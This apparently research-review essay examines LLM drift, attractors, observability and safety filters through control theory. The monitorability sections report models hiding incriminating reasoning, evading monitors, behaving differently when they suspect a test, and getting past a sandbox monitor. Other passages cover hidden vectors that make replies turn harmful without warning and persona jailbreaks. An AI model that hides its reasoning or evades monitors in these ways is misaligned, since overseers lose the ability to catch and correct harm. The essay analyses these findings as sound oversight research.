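One run can also settle, cycle and drift at once, in different respects. For example, a chatbot's advice might settle, staying the same in every reply, while its closing line cycles between two stock sentences and its tone drifts, growing a little more flattering each time.

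### Paraphrasing in a loop

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. Each round normally started from only the latest version. The software generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable one.

They measured the difference between two versions by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled so that 0 means identical. Their periodicity score is 1 minus the average distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. On English sentences, Llama3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A direct paraphrase had an edit distance of 0.68, which would give a score of 0.32.

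A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Better evidence is that even rounds resembled other even rounds, and odd rounds resembled other odd rounds, more than the two groups resembled each other.

Much of this cycling comes from the task. If B is a paraphrase of A, then A is a paraphrase of B, so a model that has to change the wording can return to the earlier version. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required a paraphrase that differed from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds. Repeated polishing and back-and-forth translation produced two-round cycles, as paraphrasing did.

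The cycle persisted under random switching between four prompts and alternation between four models. It also persisted at higher temperatures, until the text became nonsense. In another test, Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round. Synonyms lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73, random insertions and deletions to 0.66, and word swaps to 0.62. Some of this fall may come from the edits themselves, if both versions being compared had been edited separately.

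The loop has an attractor that withstands fairly large disturbances when movement is measured by edit distance. A measure of meaning might show hardly any movement, since the models with the strongest cycles also tended to preserve meaning best. The result applies most directly to software that makes a model rewrite its own notes repeatedly. It applies less directly to an ordinary chat, which keeps the earlier messages in the context and receives new ones.

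### Divergence from a reference model

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compares a test model's next-token probabilities at each turn t of a conversation with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the same conversation and the original goal. It measures the difference, D(t), as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart.

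In one experiment, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules while new requests conflicted with those rules more and more. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated within a band and didn't grow steadily. With reminders of their goal at turns 4 and 7, the simulated customers' average divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's ratings rose from about 2.8 to about 3.4 out of 5.

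Dongre and colleagues explain the band by a restoring force that pulls the conversation back towards an equilibrium. To test this, they fitted the line

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b · D(t).

A negative slope b means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise, with an equilibrium at −a/b. All the fitted slopes were negative.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose there is no restoring force, and D(t) is a fresh random draw around a mean μ at every turn. The expected next value is then always μ, so the expected change is μ − D(t), which gives a = μ and b = −1. The change contains the noise of two turns and D(t) accounts for one of them, so the fitted line explains half of the variance. For GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, the reported slopes are −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explains 49% of the variance for both. Noise around a constant level therefore fits these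 results well. The results are also only weak evidence against steady growth, because eight turns give only seven changes, and even a random walk tends to produce a negative slope in such a short series.

A negative slope also doesn't guarantee stability. According to the fitted line, each turn multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by 1 + b, where b is the slope, so the deviation shrinks only if b is between −2 and 0. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b is −2.44. Taken literally, this means a deviation of 1 becomes −1.44 after one turn and about 2.1 after two, and the swings keep growing. Dongre and colleagues still count this as a success for reminders, because the fitted equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the fitted equilibrium rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

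Even if D(t) were truly level, both models could be drifting, because D(t) stays flat if they change in the same way. A model can also break a user's rules while D(t) stays level. In the paper's example of the rewriting task, LLaMA-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words but wrote 170 on turn 2 and 160 on turn 3, then returned to 125 after a reminder. A user who needs the limit would call this drift even if D(t) didn't change.

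### Drift away from the assistant persona

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the internal activations of three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model play 275 characters, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost, and averaged its activations for each. The difference between the model's default average and the average over the characters is a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual helpful-assistant persona.

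They then ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with another AI model playing the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the models stayed near the assistant end of the axis. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models and with each of three simulated users.

The meaning of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. If so, the model has little tendency to drift by itself and moves mainly in response to the conversation. But the 10% is hard to interpret because the change also depends on the previous position, which the regression left out. Including it would test directly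 whether the model tends to stay near its previous position.

In a case study, the opening message told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker of inside information. The model's position fell out of the assistant range, and later requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. Lu and colleagues interpret this as an "Assistant attractor". But an attractor should draw the system back once the disturbance stops, and in this conversation the user asked the kind of question that restores the persona. A chat has no undisturbed condition, since somebody has to write the next message. For systems with continuing input, control theorists use *input-to-state stability*, which means that once the effect of the starting state has died away, the system's distance from the attractor stays within a bound that depends on the size of the input. Applying this to a chatbot would require a measure of how strongly a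 message pushes the model, and there seems to be no accepted one.

A model's position on the axis is only moderately related to harm. Lu and colleagues generated 2,750 opening turns with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions, one at a time. The opening position had an absolute correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers. Models near the assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate also depended on the character. "Angel" and "demon" lie at a similar distance, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

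To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues limit the activations while the model runs. If h is the activation vector, v the axis (scaled to length one) and c the lowest permitted position, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − c, 0),

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along v. With c = 5, a position of 7 stays as it is, and a position of 3 moves up to 5. This is state feedback, unlike steering with a fixed vector. They set c close to the default persona's average position and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

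The limit cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. These jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without the limit, so a 60% cut would leave a success rate of about 26% to 36%. The 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic, since Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests. The model can't leave the permitted range in the layers with the limit, yet a good share of its answers to these jailbreaks are still harmful. None of the three models studied was a frontier model or a reasoning model.

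### A theorem about exponential decay

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, makes the more pessimistic claim that information about the right answer decays exponentially along an unbroken chain of reasoning. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and let P(t) be the error rate of the best possible predictor that sees only the state at step t. The *decision advantage* is ρ(t) = 1 − 2P(t). It is 1 if the state determines the answer and 0 if the predictor can do no better than chance.

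The theorem assumes that the process is a contraction. This means that each step multiplies the total variation distance between any two probability distributions over states by at most η, where η is below 1. This distance measures how easy the two distributions are to tell apart. After t steps, the advantage ρ(t) is then at most ρ(0) · η^t. If ρ(0) = 0.8 and η = 0.99, the advantage is below 0.2 after 138 steps.

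The proof is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Liao doesn't derive from how language models work. The assumption is false for a model that only appends tokens. Two different texts of equal length stay different whatever the model adds, so they remain as easy to tell apart as before, and η is 1. If the question is in the prompt, the best possible predictor can read it there at any step. The assumption also fails for a sliding window, which loses old tokens, because two windows that end in different tokens still differ one step later. A contraction can appear only over C steps or more, once new tokens have filled the whole window, and it may be extremely weak. A real model may still fail to use information in its text, but the theorem doesn't describe that failure.

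It is also odd to call this instability, because control engineers consider a contraction a strong form of stability, in which any two runs grow more alike however different they were at the start. Liao's numerical illustration, in which each state is a fraction of the previous one plus noise, is a standard example of a stable system. In such a system, the effects of early errors fade at the same rate as those of the right answer.

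Liao's experiments don't test the theorem, and none of them measures η. The first simulates agents that have to guess a unique sequence of actions, which becomes exponentially harder with length for reasons unrelated to information loss. The second, a walk along a line with random backward steps, would isolate the effect of length, but the paper reports no results for it. In the third, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o played a text game, and they explored more and backtracked less when they had periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves. But that rule would reduce backtracking under almost any theory. The software also stored the model's choice for each room and set of available actions and reused it. If it did this within a single run, the agent without resets would have had to repeat its earlier choice whenever it returned to a room with the same actions available.

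### Accuracy on longer and longer tasks

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. The study asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to repeat one operation N times, such as replacing a letter with the next one in the alphabet. The models had no tools, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct.

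The data rejected the exponential fall in LeCun's formula for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short problems and then collapsed, around lengths between 7 and 344 steps. Hou and colleagues describe the curves by

accuracy = exp(−β · N · α^(N−1)),

where β is the initial error rate and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra step. With β = 0.0001 and α = 1.05, accuracy is 95% at 50 steps and 29% at 100. A constant error rate that also gave 95% at 50 steps would give 90% at 100.

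Hou and colleagues infer that early errors affect later ones, but their curves don't establish this because they compare problems of different total lengths. Even if errors were independent of one another, they could be more frequent in longer problems, perhaps because the model has more trouble tracking which step it is on.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that accuracy usually falls more slowly than exponentially, because only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. But if a fixed 5% of tokens carry a constant risk, the decay is still exponential, though 20 times slower than if every token did. For the decay to be slower than exponential, the number of risky tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. If it grows with the logarithm of the text's length, accuracy falls as a power of the length, and if it stops growing, accuracy levels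 off. In Hou and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, every position matters.

The tasks that models can complete have kept getting longer in 2026. Task length is usually measured as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. This growth neither refutes nor supports Liao's theorem. The theorem excludes outside signals, but an agent on a long task can run tests and read error messages. It also gives no value for η, so it is consistent with any task length reached so far. Hou and colleagues count operations that a model performs without such checks, so a model may fail on a few hundred letters and still finish a long programming job. Task length doesn't measure stability either, because a run in which the model drifted off course and recovered still counts as a success.

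### Stable patterns can be harmful

In the toy model of majority letters, bbb withstands a stray letter just as well as aaa. If b stands for something harmful, the harmful pattern is as stable as the safe one.

One harmful step may make the next more likely, just as replies in French lead to more French. Suppose an agent with a clean record takes a harmful step 5% of the time, and a harmful plan needs 20 such steps in a row. The probability of completing the plan is about 1 in 10^26 if the steps are independent, but about 1.9% if each harmful step raises the probability of the next to 95%. A tester who checks only single steps from clean starts would measure 5% in both cases.

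A case study by Lu and colleagues may show such a pattern. A user kept insisting to Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. The model hedged at first, then began to confirm the user's theories, and kept doing so after the user mentioned worried relatives. Its activations stayed far from the assistant end. The user's messages and the model's replies seem to have reinforced each other, so the stable pattern may be a property of the user and model together, as it can be of a system of several models and tools.

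A model that resists disturbance also resists correction. In the toy model, an operator needs two a's in a row to undo what an adversary did with two b's. Lengthening the window to seven letters raises this to four for both. Something similar happened in the paraphrasing experiments, where a prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered the periodicity score only from 0.80 to 0.67.

A designer therefore has to specify which behaviors should be stable and against which disturbances. The model should keep refusing dangerous requests for as long as it runs, despite pressure from users, text planted on web pages, unlucky samples and its own mistakes. Its current plan should change when the operator objects or new evidence arrives. Even a small disturbance should end a harmful pattern. No single degree of stability can meet all these requirements, and the model has to respond differently to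 the same words depending on who wrote them.

An experimenter could test for this by starting some runs in harmless states and others in harmful ones, disturbing them all, continuing with the same neutral messages, and recording how long each takes to recover. Most of the conversations in these studies started from the model's default behaviour, but the one with the inside-information broker started from a harmful state. By the end of that conversation, Qwen's activations were back in the assistant range, but it refused in only half of the runs when the user asked for help with a fake passport.

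## Can an overseer tell what state the model is in?

A controller that reacts to a system needs some information about that system's state. A thermostat needs only a temperature reading. Stopping an AI agent before it does damage is harder, because the overseer has to anticipate the damage from signs that may be anywhere in the text or the activations.

Even an observable system may reveal its state too late. For example, suppose a machine has a hidden counter. At each step, if the counter is above zero, the machine prints a and lowers the counter by one. Once the counter reaches zero, the machine prints b forever. If the counter starts at 3, the machine prints aaabbb and so on, and if it starts at 5, the machine prints aaaaabbb and so on. Every starting value gives a different sequence, so the machine is observable. But an observer who has seen only a's knows only that the counter was above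 zero when the machine printed the last a. If b stands for deleting a database, the observer can determine the state only after the database is gone.

An observer who can also send inputs may be able to learn more about the machine's state. If the machine had a test button that made it print its counter, one press would reveal the count. Whether an observer can tell two states apart therefore depends on the inputs the observer can send as well as the outputs the machine produces.

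### What each party can see

A chatbot user sees their own messages and the replies, but often not the system prompt, tool results or full reasoning text. A company building on someone else's model knows its own system prompt but may not see the reasoning. Outside evaluators can face restrictions too. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI temporarily asked the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, to use only OpenAI's models when processing the full reasoning of OpenAI's models. AISI objected that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

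The developer can record every token and every activation. Since a transformer's text is its state, the developer knows the state completely. But the developer lacks a readout that turns this state into the quantity of interest, such as whether the agent is about to do harm.

Instead of working out what state the model is in, an overseer can copy the state and run the copy ahead in an isolated environment. With greedy decoding and no outside input, the copy does exactly what the original will do. But an agent receives new messages and tool results, which the overseer would have to guess, and random sampling would require running many copies.

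### Hidden prompts and hidden memory

If the user can see the whole text, a language model is trivially observable. Liu and colleagues examined four ways of hiding part of the state in a single position in front of the user's prompt:

- a fixed token;
- a fixed vector that matches no token, made by averaging the vectors of ten random tokens;
- a one-step memory, which the software rewrites at every step from the model's m highest-scoring next tokens;
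- a fading memory, which blends each new entry with an average of all earlier ones.

With the two memories, the user knew the starting content but not m, which lay between 1 and 20. The researchers ran each model under greedy decoding on ordinary sentences, with many different hidden settings, and looked at up to 100 tokens of output. They then measured the largest group of settings that gave exactly the same text:

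| Hidden part | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed token | 35% | 20% |
| Fixed vector | 70% | 15% |
| One-step memory | 80% | 30% |

The fading memory wasn't observable either. Some of these failures of observability are probably harmless. A single stray token in front of a sentence may have no effect, and two hidden tokens that have no effect look the same to an overseer. Which token is there matters only if some later message makes the model's outputs differ.

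A real system prompt is much longer and affects the output more, but a short reply still can't identify it. There are far more possible 500-token prompts than 100-token replies, so under greedy decoding many prompts must share a reply.

Liu and colleagues also optimised a user prompt to make GPT-2 respond differently to each of 1,000 hidden tokens. This reduced the largest group of indistinguishable tokens to about 1% of the total. Their prompt was a freely chosen vector, which a user can't type into a chat window. Still, the result suggests that questions designed to expose differences reveal more than ordinary conversation does.

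In another experiment, they built hidden vectors that act like the counter. For a given user prompt, the reply begins exactly as it would under a harmless hidden vector and later turns harmful. A user reading the reply gets no warning before it diverges from the harmless version. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards and left the model's weights unchanged.

In these experiments, each hidden setting led to a different sequence of activations, even when the text was the same. Liu and colleagues conclude that the provider can control trajectories that the user can't observe. A provider can also inspect these trajectories, so this kind of hiding is a problem of access and disclosure. Showing an auditor the system prompt could solve the problem for that auditor.

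### Recovering a prompt from activations

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random initial weights, any two different prompts within a transformer's context length give different final vectors at the last token, even after training. This property, called injectivity, means that the final vector loses no information about the prompt, even though several parts of the network map different inputs to the same output.

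To prove this, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. The network consists of real-analytic (very smooth) functions, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights miss it with probability one. They construct one set of weights that separates the prompts, which rules out the first case. They also show that a finite number of gradient-descent steps can't move the weights into the thin set. Since a finite context allows only finitely many prompts, the result covers all pairs at once.

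The proof requires exact arithmetic, but real computers always round. Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, the rounding of numbers to a coarse grid, among the ways to create collisions. For example, a final vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, there are 2^80,000 prompts of 5,000 tokens, so some must share a vector. Such collisions may be extremely hard to find. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found none.

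The paper also gives an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. At the first position, it tries vocabulary tokens until one produces the recorded activation. It then keeps that token and does the same at the next position. A 1,000-token prompt takes at most about 66 million trials, whereas guessing the whole prompt at once would be infeasible. Recovery from the last position's activation alone is possible in principle, but the paper leaves an efficient method to future work.

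*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and that a search over arbitrary input vectors may produce an input quite unlike the original. This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns prompts made of tokens. The paper counts a model as invertible in practice if someone can find an inverse.

Invertibility matters for privacy, because anyone who obtains a model's stored activations may be able to reconstruct the conversation. It does little for oversight, because the developer already has the prompt and learns nothing new about the state by recovering it. Injectivity guarantees that a prompt that leads to sabotage produces different activations from one that doesn't, but the difference may be tiny, and the theorem gives no way to tell which activations lead to sabotage.

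### Reasoning text as a partial observation

Chain of thought is attractive to overseers because people can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why it should also contain useful information. While computing each token, a transformer passes activations only from earlier layers to later ones, so it runs out of layers if a calculation has too many steps that each need the result of the one before. To continue, the model has to write an intermediate result as a token and read it back in, using the text as working memory.

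Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* to think out loud, on tasks too hard to do otherwise, from the *propensity* to do so on tasks that don't require it. Necessity gives stronger evidence, because propensity is a habit that training can change. If an attack requires long written reasoning and none appears in the text, the model probably isn't planning one, provided the overseer can understand what it wrote. But even on hard tasks, the text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some harmful acts, such as deleting a file, need hardly any reasoning.

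*Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. They are separate requirements, because legible text can still leave out reasoning that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a measure of each that is easy to run. In an April 2025 test reported by Exame, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava later objected that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it, and other measures classed many of the same explanations as faithful.

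How much an overseer can infer from the absence of incriminating text depends on how often harmful runs contain it. Suppose one run in 101 is harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 100. If 90% of harmful runs contain incriminating text and no harmless runs do, its absence lowers the odds to 1 to 1,000. If the rate among harmful runs drops to 20%, its absence lowers the odds only to 1 to 125. An overseer who still assumes 90% would then underestimate the odds of harm eightfold.

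Recent models seem to be moving in this direction. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controlled its reasoning text better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests it could sometimes evade monitors, mostly when the testers had told it to. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol. These findings concern what Astra can do under instruction, so they don't establish how often it would hide anything in ordinary use.

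The necessity argument is also getting weaker. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on an AISI study, Astra can solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. The study also found that newer models are better at leaving out specified content on request, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers must measure what dangerous things a model can do without written reasoning before they rely on monitoring that reasoning. The mathematics result doesn't directly show what sabotage a model could carry out this way, but it means that a task must be harder before an overseer can expect the text to reveal anything.

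In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and a team at OpenAI (2026) trace these changes to ordinary ways of improving models. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase its control over the reasoning it does write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the team expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

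Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. The text can still determine the whole state, so formal observability need not change even though more of the reasoning is not written down. The experts Fortune quotes worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further.

A model can also feed vectors back to itself instead of tokens. Liu and colleagues prove that for some of these models, an observer can't determine the state from the output, however long they watch. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show that a trained model would behave this way. A developer could still record the vectors, but would have to work out what they mean.

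### When more evidence makes a monitor worse

A real monitor can do worse with more information, whereas an ideal observer never would, because it could ignore what doesn't help. In an AISI simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. One plausible explanation is that the monitor accepted the agent's justifications. AISI also warns that models of the same family may have the same blind spots.

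In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI tested models in a weakly protected simulated sandbox and found that recent ones got past a monitor that saw only actions more often than earlier ones did. The figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try, which were the majority for one model. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

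A developer could run two monitors, one given only the model's actions and one also given its reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. Persuasive reasoning then couldn't cancel an alarm based on the actions, but the developer would get more false alarms.

### State-space models

For linear systems, engineers can test observability with a short calculation. Suppose the hidden state starts as a list x of N numbers, each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix A, and the output is C times the state. With no input, the successive outputs are Cx, CAx, CA²x and so on. The system is observable exactly when the matrices C, CA, …, CA^(N−1), stacked on top of each other, form a matrix of rank N. The outputs then give enough independent equations to solve for all N numbers in x.

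Suppose a car moves at a constant speed, and its position increases by that speed at each step. An observer who sees only the position can subtract two successive readings to get the speed, so the system is observable. If the position didn't depend on the speed, the observer couldn't work out the speed from any number of readings.

The rank test gives only a yes or a no. If each step added only a thousandth of the speed to the position, the system would still pass, but estimating the speed from a noisy sensor's readings would take a long time. Engineers measure the degree of observability with the observability Gramian, a matrix that adds up how strongly each direction of the state shows in the output over time.

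State-space language models update a hidden vector with equations of this form, which is why Nosrati and colleagues see them as a way to apply control analysis to a model's internals. The tests apply directly to a single layer with fixed matrices. In Mamba, the best-known of these models, the matrices depend on the input, so a test result holds only for the text it was computed on. The tests also don't apply directly to a complete model, because it has nonlinear operations between these layers.

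*Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* tests a related measure, the Influence Score, on three Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each token, the score combines how strongly the token enters the hidden vector, how much of its effect survives each later step, and how strongly the vector affects the output, then adds up the results for all later positions. If a token adds 1 to one number in the hidden vector and half of that survives each step, its effects on successive outputs are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The score measures a token's influence on later outputs, and only indirectly how visible the state is.

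The calculation treats the matrices as fixed once the text is given, although in Mamba a token also changes the matrices and so determines what the model keeps or forgets. A token that makes the model discard an earlier instruction could have a large effect that the score misses. The algorithm also uses absolute values, so it counts two effects in full even when they cancel each other.

The evidence is also thin. The study used about ten prompts per category. Later tokens have more influence according to its abstract, but earlier tokens do according to its results section. The abstract also reports that only one model ranked content words above function words, while the results section reports that all three did. The study claims that the score grows with the logarithm of model size, but two of its three models are the same size. On factual prompts, the score was 112 for the small model,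 193 for a model about 20 times larger, and 271 for another model of the larger size trained on different data. The study did not test whether the score could be used to warn of harmful behaviour.

### What a controller has to see, and how early

Linear control theory calls a system *detectable* if any part of its state that its outputs don't reveal fades on its own. An overseer can safely miss an agent's passing preference for one word over another, because it will fade without correction. But the overseer needs to be able to see a plan to delete the backups or a false belief about who has authority to give orders, because these may persist.

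Whether the model suspects it is being tested may also belong on the list. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. If the suspicion changes what a model does, a monitor that worked in tests may fail in real use. Nobody has established a complete list of such features, and it probably differs from task to task.

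A correction works only if the overseer can detect the problem and finish intervening before the harm becomes irreversible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that monitors are meant to block actions before they cause harm, and report that some of the properties this depends on are weakening faster than they had expected.

Some review happens after the agent has acted. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents arrived about 30 minutes after a session, and that at Anthropic and OpenAI a warning could come after someone had merged the code. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes. This delay may be acceptable for a faulty code change, which engineers can reverse, but probably not for a leaked password.

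An experimenter could measure the required lead time by collecting simulated runs that end in harm and cutting each one off at several points before the irreversible step. At each point, the experimenter would test whether a monitor detects the danger (the next section discusses classifiers trained for this) and whether a correction still prevents the harm. A feature is useful for control only if the monitor can detect it while a correction still works. No one appears to have published both measurements on the same runs for frontier agents.

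## Can a controller keep a running model out of harmful states?

In the contest Soatto and colleagues described, a user drives the bot towards toxic text, and the designer tries to delay this while changing harmless replies as little as possible. We can solve this contest by hand for the toy model of majority letters. Starting from aaa, a user who writes every second letter wins on the second turn. This happens even if the designer can replace the model's letters, because the designer has no better reply than the model's own, a.

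Real conversations are far too large to solve this way. With only ten possible messages and ten replies per turn, five turns allow ten billion conversations. The designer has to find the best defence against the best attack, which itself depends on the defence. Smoothing the objective makes the calculation easier but does not remove this nested problem, which is why Soatto and colleagues expected no tractable solution for the bots of 2023. Their formula for the designer's penalty also misses its stated aim. It multiplies the size of each change by e^φ − 1, where φ is the toxicity score, so changes to harmless text, which has φ = 0, carry no penalty.

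They also discuss two simpler measures. A classifier can censor messages and replies, but it may act too late, because the boundary between toxic and harmless text isn't sharp. Alternatively, the designer can have the model continue an unfinished sentence many times, estimate how often the continuations end in toxic text, and intervene early. Several later methods learn to make this estimate from data.

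### Braking before a wall

Invariance is the control-theoretic property closest to "never does harm". When a designer can intervene, a safe set only has to be *controlled invariant*, meaning that from every state in the set, the controller has some input that keeps the system inside. This is a weaker requirement than full controllability. The driver of a car whose only control is the brake can keep it from hitting a wall, even though the car can't reverse or speed up and so can't reach most positions and speeds. Similarly, a chatbot's designer needs only one acceptable continuation from each state in the safe set, which may be a refusal, rather than the ability to make the chatbot produce every sentence.

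Suppose the car is d metres from the wall, moves at speed v, and can slow down by at most a metres per second every second. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second with a = 8, that is 25 metres, so a car 24 metres away will hit the wall whatever the driver does. The backward reachable tube consists of all states from which a crash is unavoidable, including the crash itself. If we set a time limit, it contains only the states from which a crash within that time is unavoidable.

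A *value function* gives the smallest margin that will occur under the best possible control. For the car it is

V = d − v²/(2a).

At 40 metres, V is 15, so the car can stop with 15 metres to spare. At 24 metres, V is −1, so the car would need one more metre to stop.

A safety filter can leave the driver in control while V is positive and brake fully when V reaches zero. If the filter checks V only every tenth of a second, the car travels two metres between checks, so the filter has to brake at V = 2. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor, a fallback policy that takes over in an emergency, and a rule for switching between them. In the car, the monitor calculates V, the fallback policy is full braking, and the switching rule is the threshold on V.

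The set of states from which the car will crash if nobody brakes is much larger. At 20 metres per second and 100 metres from the wall, a car that doesn't brake crashes in five seconds, even though V is 75. A forecast that assumes no intervention therefore shows that someone has to act, but not whether it is already too late.

### Barrier functions

A filter that waits for V to reach zero brakes abruptly. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero at the edge and negative outside. In every safe state, the controller must have some input that satisfies

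dh/dt ≥ −κ · h,

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h in place of κ · h.) A controller that keeps to this condition lets h shrink only in proportion to its current size. So h(t) is at least h(0) · e^(−κt), which never reaches zero.

For the car, we can use V as h. If the car brakes at rate b, then h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a). Full braking makes this zero, so the controller can always meet the condition. The least braking that meets it is a(1 − κh/v), or none if this is negative. With κ = 0.5, a car at 20 metres per second has to start braking 65 metres from the wall. At the same speed, the minimum braking is 5 metres per second squared at 40 metres and the full 8 at 25 metres. *Minimal correction* means that the filter changes the driver's input only as much as needed to satisfy the condition. The survey *Large Language Models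 in the Loop* (2026) describes filters of this kind that correct a language model's commands before a machine carries them out.

The condition keeps h above zero but lets it get arbitrarily close, so a small modelling error could push it below zero. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, designed a filter that keeps the system at least a chosen distance from the toxicity threshold. They prove that the system always keeps this margin if it starts from a suitable state, and they simulated the filter on a small transformer.

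### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied backward reachability to language models. Their method, BRT-Align, works as follows:

1. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets gives the text so far a probability c of being offensive. The margin is 0.5 − c, and the failure set contains all texts whose margin is zero or less.
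2. A small neural network reads the latest token's activations in one layer of the model. From these it estimates V, the lowest margin the text will reach if the model continues under greedy decoding.
3. If V is zero or less, the monitor raises an alarm, and software can stop the reply or call a person.
4. If V falls to a chosen threshold, the filter tries random changes to the activations, up to a fixed size, and applies the one with the highest V.

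The network can be trained in two ways. RL-BRT-Align works backwards from the end of each recorded reply, and the value at each token is essentially the smaller of the margin there and the value at the next token. Suppose a reply contains an insult and then withdraws it, so that the margins at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The values are then −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.1, so the monitor should warn from the first token. Sample-BRT-Align labels every token with the final margin, here 0.1, and so treats the whole reply as safe.

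V is a forecast for a model that nobody steers. Karnik and Bansal call harm "inevitable" when V is zero or less, but this means only that harm is forecast if nobody intervenes. V doesn't show whether a correction would work or how long one could wait. The filter leaves most replies alone, but when it acts, it searches for the change that gives the highest V within the allowed size, rather than the smallest change that would be enough.

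The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. On Llama2-7b, RL-BRT-Align flagged 98.5% of the replies that ended up offensive and passed 75.0% of the others. The figures for Sample-BRT-Align were 96.0% and 84.0%. Of two earlier methods, one flagged almost every reply and the other almost none. About 14% of Llama2-7b's replies to one set of test prompts were offensive. At that rate, about 61% of RL-BRT-Align's alarms would be false.

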